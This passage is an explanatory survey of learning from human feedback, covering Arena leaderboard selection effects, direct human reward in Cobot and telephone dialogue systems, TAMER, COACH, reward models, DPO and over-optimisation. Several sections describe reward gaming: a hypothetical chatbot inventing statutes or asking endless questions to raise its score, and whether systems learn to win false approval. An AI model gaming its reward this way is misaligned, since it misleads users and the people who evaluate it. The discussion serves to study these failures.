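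Each round begins by training a small neural network on all the comparisons so far. The network reads a numerical representation of a prompt and predicts its score, using the Bradley–Terry formula to relate scores to choices. The algorithm then picks two prompts to compare. The first is the one with the highest predicted score, h(x). The second is the one with the highest value of

h(x) + ν · d(x)

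where d(x) measures how uncertain the network is about prompt x, and ν sets how much that uncertainty counts. Uncertainty is high for prompts unlike those already tried and unlike the first pick. The algorithm therefore tests its current favourite against a rival that is either promising or unfamiliar. The user sees one reply from each prompt and picks the better reply, and the next round begins.

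Lin and colleagues ran 150 rounds on each of 30 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, and APOHF did better on average than three alternatives. When the task was to name the larger of two animals, the best initial prompt was an instruction to choose the second animal in each pair, which scored 30%. The best prompt scored 55% after 60 rounds and 100% after 120. When the task was to classify text as positive or negative, the score was still zero after 60 rounds but reached 90% after 120. At 30 seconds per comparison, 120 rounds would take a person an hour.

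In these experiments, a program simulated the user's choices based on each prompt's accuracy on 20 test questions. The researchers rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, a prompt one standard deviation better than another wins more than 99.99% of comparisons. Real evaluators disagree far more. When the researchers made the simulated choices noisier, APOHF's advantage shrank, and at high noise all the methods performed about equally. The results therefore support APOHF's method of choosing pairs, but they do not show how many comparisons real users would need.

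The researchers also used a version of the algorithm to pick the best of 50 replies to a question, with a reward model in place of the person. When asked what there is to do in Atlantic City, the system went from a one-paragraph answer scoring 82 to a long numbered list scoring 180 within 20 rounds. Because the reward model assigned the scores, the experiment cannot show that people would prefer the list.

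In *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models as Evolutionary Engines*, Lanzi and Loiacono (2023) of the Politecnico di Milano used ChatGPT to evolve ideas for games, and designers selected among them by voting on the messaging app Telegram. For recombination, the researchers gave ChatGPT two ideas and told it to combine them into a new game. For mutation, they gave it one idea and told it to change a single aspect, such as the goal or the player's controls. They had also tried swapping individual words for synonyms and antonyms, but this did not produce enough variety.

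Thirty-five people took part actively in one or both of two four-day experiments, one on board games and one on minimalist video games. They rated each idea as positive, neutral or negative. The population was ten ideas, and every 25 new ratings triggered another round of breeding. Over 30 rounds, the participants rated 40 ideas in each experiment, giving 799 ratings for board games and 1,025 for video games. Each idea had 20 or more ratings on average, far more than one user could have provided before tiring. The board game descriptions were longer, which may be why they attracted fewer ratings.

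Most respondents to a follow-up questionnaire about the board games liked ones in which players cooperate to keep an ecosystem in balance. No idea in the starting population had this feature. Participants also complained that many ideas were alike and some were incoherent. The researchers blamed the similarity on the small population, which they had chosen to limit the work of rating. Only 10 people answered the questionnaire for board games and 13 for video games, and the experiments had no comparison group of ideas that ChatGPT bred without votes. The experiments show that the loop can run with real people, but not how much the votes improved the ideas.

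About 35 people joined a third trial, held at the 2023 Global Game Jam, but the loop ran for only 15 rounds and collected far fewer ratings. The participants were meeting in person and had less than a day to settle on an idea, so they had little reason to rate messages on their phones.

People can also improve an evolutionary loop without choosing the survivors. In *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*, Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025) evolved ten prompts over ten generations for tasks such as classifying news and summarising chats. An automatic score on 200 labelled examples determined each prompt's fitness. A full run could involve 20,000 model answers, which people would need about 167 hours to judge at 30 seconds each.

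In one study, researchers read a language model's output as it mutated and combined prompts, and rewrote any instructions it had followed incorrectly. Across ten tasks, one round of corrections improved results by an average of 0.75% for one evolutionary method and 1.11% for another. A second round raised the second method's gain to 1.67%. The gains are small and vary by task, partly by chance, but the corrections also take little human effort because each one affects every later mutation.

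The researchers also made the automatic scoring more efficient by testing each new prompt first on the examples where its best parent had done worst, and stopping early if it was doing no better than its parents. This used about a quarter as much text processing and lowered the final scores by 0.5% on average. Developers could try the same method with human evaluators, so that they read fewer replies from prompts that are already doing worse than their parents.

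### Public votes as selection

People already select between whole models on a large scale on Arena, the public voting site. A company can enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names and release the one visitors prefer. LMArena, as the company behind the site was then called, wrote that this helps developers learn what to release. In an A/B test, a company similarly gives different versions of a chatbot to different users and keeps the more successful one. In both cases the company creates the variants, people determine which one survives, and the winner often becomes the starting point for the next version.

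By the site's second anniversary, visitors had tested more than 400 public models and more than 300 unreleased ones, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Companies now also pay for detailed results. Revenue from Arena's evaluation service reached an annual rate of $100 million in June, eight months after its launch, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

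The site also publishes a leaderboard, and a company can use private tests to improve its position. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million contests involving 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Companies could then publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than others.

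The statistical problem is that the winner of many tests is partly good and partly lucky. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the scores of N variants, each with some random error, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

meaning that the best score is higher on average than the score of any one variant submitted alone. This is true even when all the variants are identical.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. These scores came from real visitors' votes, but the paper's largest figures come from simulations and are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

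In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the site. By its own analysis, the gain from luck is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it falls to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena added that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

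The overlapping margins don't refute the objection, because a company that can discard its lower score benefits from this random variation. But the operators are right about the simulation, and the real effect of luck is probably modest. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. On the site's Elo-like scale, that model would appear to win 53% of its contests against an equal opponent. More votes per variant would shrink the error towards the operators' figure. A lead that small can still move a model up several places when scores are close.

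Fresh votes remove the luck, but the winning version is still selected for what Arena's visitors like. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". It is, as long as visitors' votes track quality and people get the version that won. With Llama 4, people got a different version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its contests for inspection and added the publicly available version to the site.

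Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena conversations as well as using them to select models. Raising the share of this data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators pointed out that an automated judge scored ArenaHard, so the result does not directly measure human visitors' preferences. Access to the data was uneven. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together accounted for less than a third.

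### Arena's rules in 2026

The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include neither requirement. They let companies test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", but state no maximum. Arena gives the results of a private test only to the company, which can withdraw the model before the test ends. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

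Other rules address the criticism more directly. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. In its original reply to the researchers, Arena had promised this only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. A company that wants a leaderboard score for a model released early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to everyone, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. These rules make it harder to publish a lucky score or to enter one model and release another, but companies can still develop models by selecting the variants that Arena's voters prefer.

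## Reinforcement learning on rewards given directly by people

Reinforcement learning on human rewards uses people's judgments to update the policy they judged, whereas votes on Arena only help a company choose between finished versions of a model. Researchers tried direct human reward in an online chat room in 2000 and over the telephone in 2011.

### From a verdict to an update

The simplest update is called the policy gradient. The policy writes a reply, a person gives it a reward r, and the parameters θ change by

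Δθ = α · r · ∇ log P

Here P is the probability that the policy assigned to the reply it wrote, ∇ log P is the direction to move the parameters to increase log P fastest, and the constant α sets the step size. A positive reward makes the reply more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing.

Suppose the policy in the tenant example writes the careful reply 30% of the time and the overconfident reply 70% of the time. Each reply has one adjustable score, and α is 0.1. A thumbs-up (+1) for the careful reply raises its probability to about 33%. A thumbs-down (−1) for the overconfident reply raises the careful reply's probability only to about 31%, because ratings of more likely replies cause smaller updates.

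Real replies contain many words, and P is the product of their probabilities. A single reward therefore pushes the probability of every word in the same direction. If the tenant liked a reply that contained one false sentence, the update makes that false sentence more likely too.

Generous evaluators cause another problem. If people approve four replies in five, and approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, training reinforces most of what the policy writes. The usual remedy is to subtract the average reward, so approval counts as +0.2 and disapproval as −0.8. R1-Zero's training took this average over 16 answers to the same question. A user normally reads only one reply, so the average has to come from other conversations, which may have been easier or harder.

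*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes two practical problems with this simple method. After each update, the developer has to discard the old replies and have the changed model write new ones. Noise in the rewards can also point an update in the wrong direction, and one big step that way can ruin the model. An automatic check can score a new batch of replies with little effort after every update, but people would have to read each new batch.

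### Which reply earned the verdict

Suppose the chatbot asks where the tenant lives, explains the local rules and drafts a letter to the landlord, and the tenant then gives the whole conversation a thumbs-up. The credit assignment problem is deciding how much of that reward to assign to each reply.

The standard approach gives each turn credit for everything that follows it. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, define the return from a turn as

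R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The system then estimates Q(b, a), the average return after taking action a in situation b. An algorithm called Sarsa updates this estimate after every turn:

Q(b, a) ← Q(b, a) + α[r + γQ(b′, a′) − Q(b, a)]

where b′ and a′ are the next situation and action. In words, the estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next.

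For example, a telephone system might earn 20 points for a successful call and lose one point per turn. In one call, it asks what the caller wants, suggests a pub and gives the phone number. The rewards are −1, −1 and 19. If every estimate starts at zero, γ is 1, α is ½, and the same successful call happens repeatedly, the estimates develop like this:

| Turn | After 1 call | After 2 calls | After 3 calls | Eventually |
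|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the caller wants | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 17 |
| Suggests a pub | −0.5 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 18 |
| Gives the phone number | 9.5 | 14.3 | 16.6 | 19 |

The opening question gets credit for the caller's approval only after three calls. Even then, the system has not identified which turn made the call succeed. An unhelpful question asked in every successful call earns as much credit as a useful one, so the system has to try different actions and compare the results over many calls. Gašić and Young report that earlier methods needed 100,000 calls or more, so researchers trained their systems on simulated callers.

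### Cobot and the silence of satisfied users

Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people moved between rooms, talked, and typed commands such as "hug" to act on each other. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment. Cobot was popular before it began learning this way. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006) that it went from receiving three of every 1,000 interactions in its usual room to more than 50 after it began answering questions about who talked to whom.

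In May 2000, researchers let Cobot start acting unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, which Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Four actions changed the subject, either by proposing to discuss sports or politics or by quoting a *Boston Globe* sentence about one of them. The last two started a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces, for example, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and others join in if they agree.

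Anyone could give Cobot feedback by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted friendly commands such as "hug" and hostile ones such as "spank", but gave them less weight. It attributed each reward to its latest unprompted action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Users sometimes meant to reward its answer to a question instead, and then the wrong action got the credit.

Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, which estimated how much reward each action would bring from that person. When several users were in the room, it combined the policies it had learned for them. This let it adapt to different tastes without first learning from scarce data that people differ. It also kept a few enthusiastic users from setting its behaviour for everyone.

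Cobot took 63,123 actions between May and October, and users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, or one in 20. This feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. This would normally mean that learning had failed, but Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Users' tastes drifted, and jokes that had amused them became irritating. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. For example, a user might reward 50 of the first 1,000 actions, then only ten of the next 1,000 because they are satisfied. The average reward would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 even though the user likes the later behaviour more.

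The researchers therefore checked whether Cobot had learned what individual users rewarded. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. Its behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M came in and returned to a more even mix when User M left. Another keen trainer, User S, preferred social comments. The policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen every action equally often. Both users gave less feedback as the experiment went on.

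For most users, the policy stayed close to an even mix of actions, because they gave too little feedback or had no consistent preference. The experiment shows that direct reward can teach a system what a few dedicated people want. It gives much less evidence about everyone else, and nobody could rerun it under the same social conditions.

### Learning from telephone callers

In 2011, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues at Cambridge University described a telephone service covering about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. They recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each a task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of every call, the team asked callers to press 1 if they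 believed they had succeeded and 0 otherwise, which avoided the problem of users giving no feedback. A successful call earned the system 20 points minus the number of turns.

The policy started out random and changed after every call. It learned quickly partly because it only had to choose between 11 basic actions based on four features of the conversation, while other software handled speech and wording. It also used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that lets a rating in one situation inform estimates for similar ones. For each action, the method gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values. The system drew a random value from each range and took the action with the highest draw, so it kept testing uncertain actions but rarely repeated ones that had clearly gone badly. A developer could also use this uncertainty to decide which calls are worth rating.

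After 680 calls, callers' approval of the new policy was far higher than their approval of a random policy, and not significantly different from their approval of one trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to develop. Conventional methods needed far more conversations, roughly 100,000. Speech recognition had been slightly worse for the callers who trained the new policy.

The experiment continued for 24 days and collected 2,960 rated calls from 252 people. Performance rose and fell over a cycle of around 1,500 calls instead of levelling off as expected. Speech recognition errors became more common later on, and after the researchers adjusted for them, callers' ratings were higher in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The researchers also measured task completion by checking whether the system had supplied everything the task required. Callers' ratings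 and task completion moved together at first but diverged at around call 1,500.

In an earlier test with simulated callers, the learning method could cope with misheard speech but not with rewards that were wrong about whether the system had helped the caller. The system's success rate fell only a little when the researchers garbled up to half of what the callers said, but it fell much further when they made 30% of the rewards wrong.

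### Why competent systems are harder to judge

Gašić and colleagues then compared how callers rated successful and failed calls under three policies. The false approval rate is the share of failed calls that callers approved.

| Policy | Calls | Callers approved | Task fully completed | Approval when completed | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
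| During online learning | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Trained on a simulator | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The rise from 0.26 to 0.57 need not mean that the system had learned to fool its callers, since the highest rate, 0.68, belongs to the policy trained on a simulator, which had never received a reward from a real caller and so could not have learned to exploit one. The researchers' explanation is that people easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but find it harder to recognise when the system behaves sensibly, and then lean towards approval.

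Different kinds of failure may also explain part of the rise. A random policy might recommend the wrong restaurant, while a good one might find the right pub and leave out the postcode. The strict measure counts both as failures, but approving the second call is a smaller mistake. Callers could also cause a failure by forgetting to ask for something. The middle row covers everything from the random start to the final policy, so it can't show whether training on ratings made false approval more common.

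Direct human reward becomes less informative as the system improves and its remaining mistakes become harder to notice. Completing the task raised the chance of approval by 54 percentage points under the random policy, but by only 26 points under the simulator-trained policy.

The researchers next tested whether removing doubtful ratings would help. They trained one policy on 1,952 recorded calls and another on the 1,362 of those calls in which the caller's rating matched whether the task was completed. The second policy did better with simulated callers, although it had learned from 30% fewer calls.

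*On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) reports a second experiment, in which the team applied the same filter to live training. The new system used 129 features of the conversation and 16 actions. It learned only from calls in which the rating and the completion check agreed, which were 1,081 of the first 1,274. This time learning was smooth. In a separate test of about 400 calls per policy, the policy trained on people succeeded in 96.8% of calls. A policy trained on 10,000 simulated conversations succeeded in 93.5%, and one trained on 100,000 in 91.2%. The extra simulated practice may have fitted that last policy too closely to the simulator.

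The success rates appear to be based on callers' own judgments, which the 2011 results give good reason to distrust. The filter also worked only because the researchers had set the tasks and knew what a complete answer contained. Nobody has such a checklist when a real tenant asks about a deposit. A developer who does have one could use it alone as the reward, and the researchers did not test whether adding callers' ratings would improve on that.

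### How people give reward

Reinforcement learning treats reward as a measurement of what the system has just done, but people often use it to communicate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. The teachers could send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object.

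On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still making many mistakes, so its improvement does not explain the imbalance. Some said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped punishing it because punishment had no visible effect.

People also gave rewards for things the robot had not done yet. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to get the robot to pick it up. The instructions had described rewards as feedback, and the algorithm credited each reward to what had just happened, so it could not use rewards as suggestions.

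Feedback became more frequent during these sessions, whereas with Cobot it declined. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realised the robot was learning from them. The studies are compatible, because a person in a short session is still trying to get a result, while a Cobot user who already had one could stop giving feedback.

How people reward a behaviour also depends on what they have seen the learner do before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing certain squares. The dog actually followed a script and did not learn from their feedback. It first behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and then took the same acceptable but roundabout route for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog behave badly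 gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen it behave acceptably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-up may mean "good", "better than usual" or "keep going", and the wrong interpretation can do harm. A system that maximises its total reward can increase that total by repeating any step that people praise. For example, a tenancy chatbot that users praised for every clarifying question could collect more reward by asking questions indefinitely than by giving advice. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which these "positive reward cycles" led to unintended behaviour.

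### TAMER and COACH

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which treats a person's reward signal as a label for how good a recent action was. The system learns to predict this label and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because the method assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences. This removes the incentive to repeat a praised step just to accumulate more praise.

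TAMER also updates its predictions only when the trainer gives a signal. It does not treat silence as a reward of zero, because a silent trainer may be distracted or satisfied. This rule addresses the problem behind Cobot's falling average reward.

Some tasks move too fast for a person to judge each action separately, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions based on how long people take to react. In one task, the system acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the researchers assumed that a person's signal was equally likely to refer to any moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds earlier. The last four actions before the signal, starting with the most recent, would get 0%, 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the credit.

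In the video game Tetris, human reward made learning faster but did not make the final result better. Nine people trained TAMER systems that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game, when other methods had learned much less or nothing. The best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. A later version of TAMER with a deep neural network outperformed the people who trained it, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

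TAMER's prediction of human approval is an early form of reward model, so it already departs from direct human reward in the strict sense. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the person's signal straight into the update. It uses the policy gradient formula, with the signal in place of r, and interprets the signal as the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the value of action a in situation s, and V is the average value of what the policy currently does there. A positive signal therefore means "better than what you usually do".

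Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 and deserves praise if the policy nearly always takes the worst action, but has an advantage of about −5 and deserves criticism if the policy nearly always takes the best. The people who trained the virtual dog changed their standards similarly. When a policy always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback without undoing what the policy has learned.

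| Interpretation | What +1 means | What silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | One more point towards the total | Counts as zero reward |
| TAMER | This action deserves a score of 1 | Nothing |
| COACH | This action was better than usual | Nothing |

The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER failed to learn two of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still, which added up to a high predicted score. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the prediction fell and the robot began to move. The comparison shows a real flaw in TAMER, but it does not show that ordinary people would do better with COACH, because one of the researchers did all the training and knew how COACH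 worked.

COACH also depends on people giving the kind of feedback it expects. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed three kinds: whether an action is correct, how much immediate reward it deserves, and how much better it is than usual. They found that COACH could learn a poor policy under any of them, and proved that a modified version converges under all three. The proof assumes that a trainer sticks to one kind, whereas the people teaching the cake-baking robot mixed feedback with encouragement and instructions.

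### Language models with people in the loop

A language model that writes every word itself has far more options than a telephone system with 11 actions, but it can already hold a conversation before it receives its first reward. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether a modest number of live conversations could improve such a model. Crowd workers described abstract shapes, and an eight-billion-parameter model tried to pick them out of a set of ten. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model read the workers' follow-up messages and classified each of the model's moves as approved, rejected or neither.

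One version of the training used these labels as rewards of 1, −0.1 and 0 in a policy gradient. The researchers kept the penalty small because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so repeatedly punishing an unlikely reply can push the parameters without end. They also multiplied each penalty by the reply's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced it, so the penalty shrinks as the reply becomes less likely. They trained directly on the labels because they had too little data for a reward model.

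The best version's share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, but it learned by imitating only the approved moves rather than by reinforcement learning. People also gave the reward only indirectly, since a model had to interpret what they wrote.

Recent systems update more often, but most also put a model between the person and the reward. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI assistant continuously while it is in use. An automated judge rates each reply as good, bad or neither based on the user's next message. In the main experiments on personal assistants, the users were also simulated, so no person judged the replies.

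OpenClaw-RL partly solves the problem of giving one reward for a whole reply. If a user writes that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge turns the complaint into a short hint. The system gives the hint to a copy of the model and compares, word by word, how likely the copy and the original are to write the same reply. Training then lowers the probability of words that the hint made less likely, and can leave the rest unchanged. This works only when the user says what was wrong, not when they just write "thanks".

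In two other papers, people have a less direct role than the titles suggest. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations, either by having a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies or by ranking new replies with a reward model that takes account of the user's persona. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the "expert" who gives feedback during training is a model.

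Real users influence every update of Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the rewards from becoming outdated. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch, drawn from billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of user interactions.

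The closest recent example of direct human reward comes from code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment in which pressing the Tab key to accept a suggestion counts as success, and doing anything else or waiting ten seconds counts as failure. This result is used directly as the reward, without a reward model or automated judge. Credit assignment is easy because each reward applies to one short suggestion. By contrast, a tenant who asks a chatbot for advice may not find out for weeks whether the advice was any good.

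## Making slow and costly judgements go further

A programmer can accept a code suggestion with one keystroke, but judging a page of tenancy advice takes minutes. Training on slow judgements is practical only if each one influences many updates. The main way to do this is to train a reward model on a few thousand human judgements, then use it to score the millions of replies that the policy generates during training.

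Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In each training run, the policy wrote 2 million pieces of text and people made between 5,000 and 60,000 judgements, so there were between 33 and 400 scored texts for every human judgement.

### Fitting the reward model

Training follows the cycle from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy against it, and collect comparisons of the new policy's replies.

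If evaluators chose reply y⁺ over reply y⁻ to a prompt x, and r is the reward model's score, training reduces the loss

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the −ln P penalty from the Bradley–Terry model, added up over every comparison.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this formula to allow for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. If the reward model scores one option five points higher and an evaluator picks the other, the penalty is 5.0 under the original formula but only 2.9 under the adjusted one, so a careless answer has less effect on the reward model.

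Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a single number. So it started with what the language model had learned about text, and it needed human judgements only to learn what people liked.

### The penalty for drifting

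A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training writes reply y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a reply, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The average of ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's replies is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has drifted from the starting model.

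The penalty keeps the policy's replies similar to those that evaluators judged, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also keeps the text varied and coherent. In one task, people judged only whether a passage was happy, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text on topic.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the tenant example, suppose the starting model writes the careful reply 30% of the time and the overconfident one 70%, and the reward model scores them one point apart. The table shows how often the best policy would then write the careful reply.

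| β | If the careful reply scores higher | If the careful reply scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

With a weak penalty, the policy learns more from a reward model that is right and suffers more from one that is wrong.

### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula makes it possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced this method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it is usually called DPO. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the derivation starts by rearranging the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

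r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which is hard to calculate but depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so Z(x) cancels out. This leaves the loss

loss = −Σ ln σ(β ln [π(y⁺|x) / ρ(y⁺|x)] − β ln [π(y⁻|x) / ρ(y⁻|x)])

Every term is now a probability that one of the two language models can compute directly. Training raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, and needs no reinforcement learning.

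DPO saves computing and engineering work, but evaluators still have to make just as many judgements. A reward model can score a million new replies that nobody has read, whereas with DPO a new reply contributes to training only after a person or an automated judge has compared it with another.

### From 700 comparisons to weekly updates

Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The robots did almost as well as ones trained on the task's true score. The games were harder, and a set of human judgements often worked only about as well as a set 40% smaller from a program that knew the true score. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. They therefore saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further. That reasoning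 applied to clips lasting a second or two, and is much weaker when the judges are specialists who charge $50 an hour or more.

Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 judgements were enough to teach GPT-2 to continue a story in a happier or more descriptive style. People preferred the happier continuations to the original model's text 88% of the time, and the more descriptive ones 86% of the time. Using 20,000 judgements worked no better. Summarising was harder, and the main summarising models were trained with 60,000 judgements.

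Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compared replies to prompts that users had submitted to earlier versions, and the resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed explicit instructions more reliably. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human judgements. Both projects were small by the standards of language model training, but *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) cites them as evidence that tens of thousands of interactions can greatly improve a model.

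### Over-optimisation

Developers keep collecting judgements because a reward model becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it. Suppose evaluators have judged many replies about tenancy law, and the replies that cited a statute were usually better researched. The reward model learns to score such replies higher. The policy starts to cite statutes more often, and at first its advice improves. Later it cites a statute in every reply, relevant or not, and eventually makes some up, so its advice gets worse even though its scores keep rising.

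None of the evaluators made a mistake in this example. Citations correlated with quality in the old policy's replies but not in the new one's, and no evaluator had been shown an invented statute to reject. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the starting model's replies mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model was trained on few replies at the top of the scale, where the improved policy's replies fall.

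When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start of training for the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless identical rallies. In that test, a program that knew the true score supplied the judgements. Ziegler and colleagues compared early and continuous collection using judgements from real people. Evaluators preferred the summaries from continuous collection for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. For the simpler style tasks, the timing of the judgements made no difference.

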